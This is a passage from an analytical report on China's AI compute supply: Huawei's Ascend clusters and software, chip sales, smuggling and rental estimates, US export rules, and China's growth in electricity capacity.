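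Extending that design to 8,192 chips would take an enormous number of switches and optical links. *UB-Mesh* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also from Huawei, describes a network that instead lets bandwidth fall with distance. Short electrical cables connect neighboring chips directly. A rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks form a pod of 1,024, and another layer of switches joins eight pods. Compared with a conventional network that gives every chip full speed, the design uses 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules, which saves money and avoids many breakdowns. *UB-Mesh* notes that even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a link failure at least every 30 minutes. Each rack also has a spare 65th chip.

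The drawback of this design is that distant chips have to share links. Each chip in the SuperPoD can send 1.0 trillion bytes per second into the network, but a chip at the other end of the machine may receive far less. A fairer measure is bisection bandwidth, the amount of data one half of a machine can send to the other half per second. In Nvidia's rack, this is at least as much as all the chips in one half can send. Huawei has not published the figure for the SuperPoD.

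The figures 72 and 8,192 are therefore not directly comparable. Nvidia could also count thousands of chips as one machine if it accepted slower links between distant ones. Its chips communicate at 0.1 trillion bytes per second outside the rack, a ninth of the speed inside. A group of 8,192 Nvidia chips would fill 114 racks, and data would move between racks at that slower speed. Without Huawei's figures for distant links, nobody outside the company can say which machine would have the better network at that size.

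### Which models suit Huawei's machines

Huawei designed the SuperPoD for work in which most traffic stays local. Liao and colleagues analyzed the training of an in-house model with 2 trillion parameters. About 97% of the traffic came from splitting individual layers and long texts among chips. Splitting layers alone accounted for over half of the traffic, and usually involves only 8 to 64 neighboring chips. Less than 2% came from synchronizing separate copies of the model, which requires long-distance communication. In training tests, its cheaper network performed within 7% of a network with full speed between all chips. The loss would be larger for a model that needs heavy traffic between racks, or if the software placed parts of the model that communicate heavily on distant chips.

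Large machines also suit mixture-of-experts models, which divide each layer into many "experts" and send each token to only a few. DeepSeek's R1 model has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. Spreading the experts over more chips means each chip has fewer weights to read from memory. DeepSeek generated R1's answers on groups of 144 Nvidia H800s, with three experts on each chip. On CloudMatrix 384, Zuo and colleagues used 320 dies with one expert on each.

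The drawback is that every token has to travel to its experts and back in every layer. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calculates how fast the network must be to keep this from slowing the chips down. Suppose h numbers represent each token and d is the internal width of an expert. For each expert a token visits, the chip does 6hd operations and the network carries 3h bytes. The ratio is

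6hd / 3h = 2d

With V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek's V4, network transfers can finish while a chip is still calculating if the chip does fewer than 6,144 operations in the time the network moves one byte.

An Ascend 950 running at its peak 8-bit speed needs about 163 billion bytes per second of network bandwidth to meet this condition. It can send 1,000 billion, so it could lose more than 80% of its bandwidth to congestion and still keep up. A B300 does arithmetic five times as fast and needs about 810 billion. It can send 900 billion inside its rack but only 100 billion outside it. Slower chips need less bandwidth, which is why Huawei can spread these models over so many of them. But the calculation leaves out delay. When a machine serves few users at once, the messages are tiny, and the time they take to cross several switches matters more than bandwidth.

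In Huawei's tests, each 910C chip in CloudMatrix 384 generated 1,943 tokens per second running DeepSeek's R1 model. DeepSeek averaged 1,850 per H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, while serving live traffic. This is a good result for Huawei, although its figure comes from a controlled test. When Huawei's engineers required each user's next token within 15 milliseconds instead of 50, the rate fell to 538 tokens per second per chip.

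Even a perfect network would not give China more chips. In ChinaTalk's 2025 interview *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, McGuire says that US government analysts assumed China could combine chips without any loss. He thinks what matters is how many such systems Huawei can build. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 320,000 950DT chips in 2026, enough for 39 SuperPoDs. Huawei says its largest clusters can support a million processors, but one cluster of that size would use two-thirds of the chips it makes this year.

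By September 2026, Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes" to over 370 customers, according to AsiaOne. AsiaOne did not report how many chips each one contains.

### CANN and CUDA

An AI chip runs small programs called kernels, each of which performs one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Programmers write and run kernels with CUDA on Nvidia's chips and with CANN on Huawei's Ascend chips. CANN also has adapters for PyTorch, the framework in which most researchers write their models. Zuo and colleagues say these adapters make moving a model to Ascend almost effortless. That may be true of common operations, but a new kind of model needs new kernels, which programmers have to write and tune for each type of chip.

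Badly tuned software wastes much of a chip's speed. Epoch AI cites a test in which two software packages ran on the same type of Nvidia rack, and one generated nearly five times as many tokens as the other. Nvidia has improved its CUDA software for years with the help of leading AI companies, whose work exposes its weak points. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, has had much less of this help, and Huawei reports only 5,270 active developers a month. Huawei's older chips were also hard to program and could not run code written in CUDA's style, but the Ascend 950 has extra circuits to support it.

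Export controls could help CANN improve, because they give Chinese laboratories a reason to fix its problems. There is already some evidence of improvement. When DeepSeek released its V3 and R1 models, only CUDA could run them properly on the first day. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports that when V4 came out in April 2026, both CUDA and CANN could run it properly on the first day, while the software of AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, barely worked. AMD's engineers then made V4 run more than 100 times faster in under a month, which shows how quickly software for a single model can improve. But DeepSeek designed V4 partly for Ascend chips, so CANN's early success with it is weaker evidence of how well CANN would run other companies' models.

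DeepSeek has since made its work on Ascend available to others. It initially published only the CUDA version of V4's communication code, although it had tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. On September 30, it released Ascend support for six of its programming tools and libraries. The *DeepSeek V4 Flash* instructions for vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, also explain how to run the smaller V4 model on one server with eight Ascend chips.

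Shan and Patel already consider Huawei's software mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's CANN software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and notes that Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can. The two assessments only partly cover the same ground, since Shan and Patel mostly examined how DeepSeek's own models run. Nvidia's chips are also faster, so software is not the only reason laboratories prefer them.

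### Running models on Chinese chips

There is good evidence that Chinese chips can run advanced models for large numbers of users. DeepSeek has used Huawei chips for part of its paid service since the day it released V4, according to Shan and colleagues. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that by December 2026, Ascend 950s were handling "substantial production traffic" for the newer V4.1 Flash. Over two hours, the median wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

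Those speeds are high enough for almost any user. They don't show how efficient the chips are, because TechNode does not report how many chips DeepSeek used. The short wait also depended on caching, which let the system reuse earlier work on most of the input. DeepSeek has published the code, so other companies with Ascend chips can test its performance themselves.

According to a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips and that these were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Bloomberg reported that Liang was frustrated by the leak and that DeepSeek paused a further fundraising round after it. This suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine, but doesn't confirm the figures.

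Cunningham tested the ratio of four to one with a model of how the chips perform:

| Measure | Ascend 950DTs needed to match one Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 |
| Running models | 2.9–3.3 |
| Training large models | 8–10 |

Liang's ratio is therefore reasonable, if slightly pessimistic, for running models, but far too favorable to Huawei for training. The last two rows, which are estimates rather than measurements, imply that the share of peak speed Huawei's chips reach in training is only 50 to 60% of the share Nvidia's chips reach.

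If the same ratios applied to everything the two companies make in 2026, Nvidia's 25-fold lead would shrink to about 15-fold for running models and grow to 40- or 50-fold for training. The 15-fold figure probably understates Nvidia's lead, because half of Huawei's chips this year are 950PRs, which have slower memory.

### Training models on Chinese chips

Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns from trillions of tokens of text, and thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. Post-training then refines its behavior. Much of that work is generating and scoring answers, which resembles running a finished model.

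Huawei's best-known failure was in training DeepSeek's R2 model. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek could not complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, but neither that report nor Huawei's statement shows that they did any pre-training.

In June 2026, the Shenzhen government said that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). The team updated all the model's weights, which is harder than generating answers. But 1,000 chips are a small cluster, so the success is little evidence that tens of thousands can be kept synchronized. Feng (2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s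 AI self-reliance*) described Chinese chipmakers as still struggling with training.

The best evidence that Chinese chips can handle pre-training comes from the delivery company Meituan. It says it trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic chips without having to return to an earlier saved version. The model activates only about 48 billion parameters for each token. By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so 35 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁵ operations. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 chips could do this in about 33 days if they achieved 30% of their peak speed while running, the rate Huawei reported for a run on about 6,000 chips.

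Meituan's claim is plausible, but nobody outside the company has verified it. Meituan has not said how long the run took, how often chips failed or how much of the chips' speed the run used. By Cunningham's other estimates, 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s could do the same work in about two days. LongCat also scores well below the leading models in independent tests.

The chips used for LongCat may not have been fully domestic. Meituan said they had less memory than an H800's 80 GB, which rules out the 910C and the 950. Cunningham thinks they were probably Ascend 910Bs or something similar. If they were 910Bs, many probably contained logic dies made by TSMC. LongCat would then be evidence of China's skill in programming and running large clusters, but not of its ability to manufacture the chips. At the 910B's speed, 50,000 chips amount to only about 19,000 H100e, less than a quarter of the compute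 at Huawei's Horinger site.

DeepSeek's next model, V5, could provide a stronger test. The company reportedly plans to train it mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, a recent Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in 33 to 146 days. The final run may account for only a fifth of the compute used to develop a model, so a whole program would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year.

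DeepSeek's planned cluster in Inner Mongolia would be large enough, but it would take half of the 950DT chips that Epoch AI estimates for 2026, and that estimate is probably optimistic. V5's schedule may therefore depend as much on CXMT's memory production as on Huawei's software.

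## How much American-designed compute does China obtain?

American-designed chips provide about two-thirds of the compute that Chinese companies use. In spring 2026, ChinaTalk counted 1.9 million H100e of foreign chips that these companies had bought legally, smuggled in or rented abroad, and 0.9 million H100e of Chinese-designed chips, many of which contain dies from TSMC. In November 2026, Nvidia stopped its legal sales to China, the US Justice Department confirmed a criminal investigation of a suspected smuggler, and a new rule restricted rentals. China keeps the chips it already has but would struggle to replace the rented ones, which equal more than a year of Huawei's output.

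### Legal sales

China imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's slowed-down H20 chips before the US government began requiring licenses for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Because the H20 has so little computing power, China paid about $80,000 per H100-equivalent, more than three times the price of an actual H100 in 2024. The H20's fast memory justified some of the premium. The US government agreed to license the chip again in July 2025, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of it.

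The H200, which the US agreed to license in December 2025, is a much better chip. It matches the H100 in arithmetic and has more and faster memory, so each one counts as a full H100e. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. Until then the Bureau, which runs the export controls for the Commerce Department, had presumed that it would refuse such licenses. It now reviews each application for the H200 and similar chips if the sale meets these conditions:

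- The chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6.5 trillion bytes per second.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau add up to no more than half of what American customers have received.
- The exports do not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would otherwise make equal or better chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment.
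- The buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter lists remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H200 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of at least 40,000, so the rule excludes it and other Blackwell chips.

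Only exports from the United States qualified. Chips made in Taiwan had to pass through American territory, where the government could collect a 25% tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Bureau kept its presumption of refusal for sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting a license for H200s in Shenzhen than in Malaysia.

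For months, few Nvidia H200 chips reached China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, described deliveries in mid-July as negligible, although Washington had licensed a growing group of buyers. ByteDance and Tencent received the first H200s in August, after Beijing loosened its own block on imports. Washington allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported that these had to be kept in Hong Kong, which can't power them. Beijing probably set this condition, since American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

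In late August, Nvidia was still forecasting no data-center revenue from China (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). But it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That was about 2% of Nvidia's reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion that quarter.

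Nvidia said only that the chips were from its Hopper generation, which includes both the H20 and the H200. If they were all H200s at $20,000 to $30,000 each, China obtained 80,000 to 120,000 H100e, equal to 9 to 14% of Huawei's output for all of 2026. If they were all H20s at about $12,000 each, it obtained only 30,000 H100e.

On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from Chinese data-center computing, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast is weak evidence by itself, because the August forecast also assumed none and $2.4 billion of sales followed, but this time the shipments have stopped too.

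The decision came a week after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and the main advocate of selling to China, resigned as chief executive. Washington still permitted the sales, but Technopolis News reports that Beijing had already been refusing most deliveries. Nvidia's legal shipments of AI chips to China appear to be close to zero in early December 2026. This is due more to choices by Nvidia and Beijing than to American law, so shipments could resume without a new rule.

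Larger sales would have changed the balance of compute. Three million H200s would provide over three times as much compute as Huawei makes in 2026, and would more than double the 1.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk found inside China. The volume cap rules out that many, because Nvidia would first have to ship six million H200s to American customers, and it makes only about 5.9 million AI chips of all kinds in 2026. But the cap would allow half a million for every million H200s that American customers already have, which would provide more than half as much compute as Huawei makes in a year.

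### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of all the compute in China and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI estimated the quantity in two ways, from chips that disappeared from legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale inside China.

The first estimate starts with documented cases. Two of them account for almost 90% of the total:

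| Alleged source | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 |
| Aperia | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All others | 17,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 |

US prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. The prosecutors trace only $510 million worth to China, in April and May 2025, though they also allege that the front company diverted most of what it ordered. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, had imported at least 136,000 of them, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so may be in China or somewhere else that Nvidia did not look.

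Epoch AI reduces the documented total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived. It assumes between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did, and treats reports in general as about 80% accurate. Then it scales the result up, because it assumes investigators and journalists have found only about a quarter of all smuggling.

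The estimate depends heavily on that last step, as a rough calculation shows. If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, they would total about 190,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves about 150,000, and multiplying by four gives roughly 610,000. The full simulation has a median of 530,000.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is detected, so Epoch AI based its rate of one in four on other crimes, citing detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It expects chip smugglers to be easier to detect than drug smugglers, because one arrest can expose years of earlier deals. Its range is 10% to 80%, although one footnote gives the upper limit as 60%. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million H100e at a detection rate of 10% and 190,000 at 80%.

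Multiplying by four also assumes that undetected smuggling resembles detected smuggling. Large schemes like the one alleged at Supermicro involve more invoices, warehouses and witnesses, so investigators have probably found a larger share of them than of small ones, which would make the estimate too high.

Epoch AI based its second estimate on the number of vendors. Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips under American controls, so vendors advertise them openly. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters identified more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors for that year, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. The middle of those ranges is about 75 vendors with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then adds about a fifth for buyers who bypass the vendors.

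For 2025, the estimate uses a wider range for the number of vendors and allows for larger vendors during the H20 ban. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips between April and July, including about $400 million through a single seller. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI averages the two simulations, giving more weight to the documented cases. Averaging makes the range narrower than either original, which is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors differ. The methods start at opposite ends of the supply chain, but both depend heavily on what journalists found.

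Earlier estimates are somewhat lower. For 2024, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. In Epoch AI's comparison, the medians are:

| Year | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 chips, 103,000 H100e (CNAS) | 169,000 chips, 159,000 H100e |
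| 2025 | 216,000 chips, 312,000 H100e (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 chips, 480,000 H100e |

The estimates differ more in total compute than in the number of chips because Epoch AI thinks the smuggled chips were newer. It assumes that about half of those smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as more than two H100e. The general agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI also took several of its assumptions about vendors from CNAS.

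Customs data provide a more independent check. Juniewicz found a $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of their server trade. At about $18,000 per H100e, the value in the Supermicro case, servers worth that much would contain around 180,000 H100e. This amount cannot be added to the others, because some of the same servers may appear in the documented cases. But it covers only one route over two years, so a total in the hundreds of thousands is believable.

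Price helps explain the demand for smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion of chips in the Financial Times report provided about 44,000 H100e, or one H100e per $23,000. Even after the smugglers' markup, computing power on the gray market cost less than a third as much as it did in a legal H20.

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and Epoch considers it unclear whether smuggling has risen or fallen since then. The authorities have disrupted several large smuggling operations, which should reduce the flow. Newer cases look small by comparison. In one, prosecutors have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. That would be about 7,300 chips if each server held eight.

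Megaspeed may provide better evidence. The company says it cooperated with American inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If the census finds all 50,000 missing chips outside China, the rough estimate above falls from 610,000 H100e to about 430,000. If they all went to China, it rises to 790,000.

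### Rented chips

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that Chinese companies rented about 1.0 million H100e in other countries, more than they had bought legally or smuggled. Renting compute abroad was generally legal until November 2026, because American controls applied to shipments of chips, and a company that logs in to a server in Malaysia does not import chips.

Owning chips abroad was harder. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever its data center is. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that never came into use, which left some doubt about whether this requirement still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau confirmed that it did, including for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026). But the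 Bureau did not require legitimate data centers to stop using chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS clarifies export licensing requirement for advanced computing items*, 2026).

The November rule extends the controls to rentals. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows the chips will go to an overseas data center that provides a "significant volume" of compute to Chinese companies. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license. A data center that already served them has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions." Chinese companies can therefore still be using most of their rented compute in early December.

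The threshold is low: Morrison Foerster puts it at a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Meituan's LongCat 2.0 took roughly 10²⁵ operations to train, which would take 760 H100s more than eight months at 30% of their peak speed. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites if those sites share resources and balance their workloads as one system. A Chinese company could still rent small amounts from many unconnected providers, which would be enough to run models but awkward for training a large one.

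How much the rule reduces Chinese access depends on decisions the government has yet to make. The Bureau will review applications case by case, so it could approve many. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for shoppers or videos for social media users. ByteDance and other Chinese internet companies could clearly use this exemption, and the same chips can also train language models. Enforcement would have to rely on the data centers' own checks of what their customers do.

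Nobody outside these companies knows how much compute they rent. Cloud providers rarely name their customers, customs records do not cover remote access, and tenants can switch providers in weeks. When the Commerce Department announced the rule, it did not say how much computing the rule would affect, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

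If the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites are the same mix of models as the missing ones, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, almost a fifth of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all rented compute. A chip in Malaysia that Megaspeed rents to a Chinese customer counts as overseas compute, but it would move to the smuggled category if someone shipped it to China.

A forecast from the investment bank Jefferies implies a much higher figure. Jefferies expects the new rule to reduce Nvidia's 2027 data-center revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion, according to Technopolis News. At $40,000 for a B300, which counts as about 2.5 H100e, that money would buy 2.8 to 3.9 million H100e. ChinaTalk's figure measures what Chinese companies were already renting in spring 2026. If that amount grew as fast as global sales, it would increase by only about 1.5 million H100e in a year. Jefferies'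 forecast presumably also includes lost sales to data centers that serve customers from other countries. Still, the difference suggests that rented compute is more likely above ChinaTalk's median than below it.

Technopolis News also reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of having been trained on Grace Blackwell systems, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell to China. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the site that the training may have taken place in data centers outside China. If so, that would contradict ChinaTalk's view that rented chips are of little use for large-scale training, and the new rule would affect the development of Chinese models as well as their use.

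### Should American companies sell chips to China?

Huang argued that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country." Supporters of sales argue mainly that Chinese laboratories using Nvidia's chips keep writing for its CUDA software, which leaves them dependent on an American supplier, and that the money pays for Nvidia's next generation of chips instead of Huawei's.

Beijing's behavior is the best evidence for this view. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chips than rely on better ones from Nvidia. Beijing is turning away good hardware while Chinese companies are short of compute, so it must think that the imports would harm its own industry. Huawei's Ascend software also improved a great deal while export controls limited access to Nvidia's chips, which supports the same view.

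Opponents of the sales reply that chips are what China lacks most, so selling them gives up the main American advantage. Their argument is stronger if Huawei is already selling every chip it can make, as the memory shortage and rising prices in 2026 suggest. An imported H200 would then take few sales from Huawei, so it would mostly add to China's compute and do little to slow Huawei down.

The financial argument for sales is also weak at present. Chinese sales were 2% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in its last quarter, and Kress said orders for newer chips would make up for the loss. If Nvidia can sell everything it makes, Chinese customers add little to its income and compete with American customers for supply. The January rule set conditions on American orders and factory capacity to try to prevent that competition. If Jefferies is right, the overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies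 are worth far more to Nvidia, so the November rule could cost it more than the loss of the H200 did.

Both sides could be right, but at different times. The case against sales is stronger while a memory shortage limits Huawei's chip production. Once Huawei can make as many chips as its customers want, American competition would deprive it of revenue and experience, and the extra compute would matter less to China. The effect on software does not depend on Huawei reaching that point, however, and is the strongest part of the supporters' case today.

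The US government has not settled on either view. In January, the Bureau justified H200 sales as compatible with American leadership in AI. In November, it justified the limits on rentals by citing the danger that Chinese companies would train models for weapons and espionage, which they could also do with H200s they owned.

### Enforcement and Congress

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly the government has moved. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that officials inspected the company in Singapore that June. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation,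 which Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported in November 2026.

Diplomacy may be one reason for the delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department was late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the November rule, which suggests pressure for it came from outside the Commerce Department.

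The rule requires licenses for sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. It also includes a warning that the Bureau may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or new license requirements, which gives Malaysia and Singapore a reason to continue their own investigations. American companies that qualify for the rule's exclusion can keep expanding their data centers in the five countries, but they too need a license to provide significant compute to Chinese customers.

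Several bills before Congress in mid-November 2026 would have gone further. The House had passed one from Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that extends export controls to remote access. ABC News describes Senate proposals that would let Congress review licenses for chip sales to China, ask the Commerce Department to track where chips go, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. Tracking would do the most to curb smuggling, since it could reveal missing chips without relying on an informant or a reporter. Lawler's bill overlaps with the November rule, but an administration that wants a trade deal with Beijing can withdraw a rule by itself, whereas it would need Congress to repeal a law.

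## How much electricity is China adding, and can data centers use it?

China can power far more AI chips than it can make. It added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, and the new wind and solar farms should produce about 70 GW on average. All the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need only about 2 GW if they use power at the rate Epoch AI estimated for Huawei's Horinger data center. But capacity figures overstate China's advantage, because more than half of the new capacity is solar, which produces no power at night, when data centers still need it.

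### What China has built

China generated 10,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to Tian and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026). Consumption rose 5% that year to 10,368 TWh, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). Installed capacity was 3,890 GW at the end of 2025. It passed 4,000 GW in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's installed power generation capacity exceeds 4 billion kilowatts* (2026), and reached 4,160 GW by the end of October.

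China is still building quickly, but more slowly than in 2025:

| Capacity added (GW) | All of 2025 | January–October 2025 | January–October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 253 | 124 |
| Wind | 119 | 70 | about 70 |
| Coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other | 109 | about 80 | about 75 |
| Total | 543 | about 400 | about 270 |

The 2025 totals come from Mercom India's *China Installed 1.2 TW of Solar, 650 GW of Wind Capacity*, which gives a slightly lower solar figure of 311 GW. The early 2025 totals come from pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2025). The approximate figures could be wrong by 10 GW or more because they are differences between rounded national totals, including the October 2026 totals in 每日经济新闻's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦，同比增长10.9%* (2026).

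Solar installations fell most sharply in the first half of 2026. China installed 72 GW, 66% less than in the first half of 2025, according to TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV Installations Recover To 14.08 GW In July 2026* (2026). *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026) reported a 54% decline over nine months. In October, the latest month with data, China added 12.9 GW, according to the *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). That was slightly more than in October 2025, so the decline seems to have stopped.

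A change in how China pays for renewable power caused most of the drop. According to the IEA's *Renewable electricity*, new solar and wind farms received contracts for 15 to 20 years at the local price of coal power until June 2025. The government replaced these with auctions, which guarantee a lower price for a limited amount of capacity. Other projects have to find their own buyers. Anika Patel (2026) reports in *Chart: Why China's solar boom is slowing down* that developers rushed to finish before the deadline, installing 93 GW in May 2025 and only 14 GW in June. The 2026 figures therefore look especially bad because they are compared with an abnormal year. But the new system also makes solar a riskier investment. David Fishman of the consultancy Lantau Group told Patel that developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue.

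The slowdown was mostly in solar, which limits its effect on data centers. In the first ten months of 2026, China added nearly as much coal, gas, hydro and nuclear capacity as a year earlier, and those plants can run after dark. Wind additions also held steady. By the end of October, China had added about 194 GW of wind and solar, close to the government's 2026 target of 200 GW, which Fishman had thought in June would be difficult to reach.

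The China Electricity Council, the power industry's association, forecast more than 400 GW of new capacity of all types for 2026. To reach 400 GW, China would have to add 130 GW in November and December. It added about 140 GW in those months of 2025, but developers were hurrying to meet the deadlines of a five-year plan that was ending. The total for 2026 will probably be somewhat below 400 GW.

The current five-year plan calls for another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, two-thirds of it renewable. That is more than the entire capacity of the United States, but 300 GW a year would be much slower than the pace in 2025. China may well exceed this target. It also has a separate target of at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by 2030, which the International Energy Agency (IEA) expects it to beat by almost 30% (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). The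 IEA made that forecast after lowering its estimate of China's growth because of the solar slump.

### From capacity to average output

China has about 3.1 times as much generating capacity as the United States but generates only 2.4 times as much electricity. In 2025, its average power plant ran for the equivalent of 3,119 hours at full power, or 36% of the year, according to Grengy Solar's *China Adds 315 GW Of Solar in 2025*. That was 312 hours less than in 2024, and the figure fell again in 2026.

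Solar and wind farms run well below that average. The table assumes that solar farms produce 13% of their maximum output over a year and wind farms 24%, which is close to what Chinese plants have achieved in recent years.

| | Capacity added in 2025 (GW) | Average output (GW) | Output in a full year (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 41 | 359 |
| Wind | 119 | 29 | 250 |
| Total | 434 | 70 | 609 |
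| Growth in China's consumption in 2025 | | 56 | 494 |

The 434 GW of wind and solar capacity would generate about 70 GW on average. That covers all of the growth in Chinese electricity consumption, with about 14 GW left over. With more pessimistic capacity factors of 12% for solar and 22% for wind, the average would be 64 GW, which would also cover the growth.

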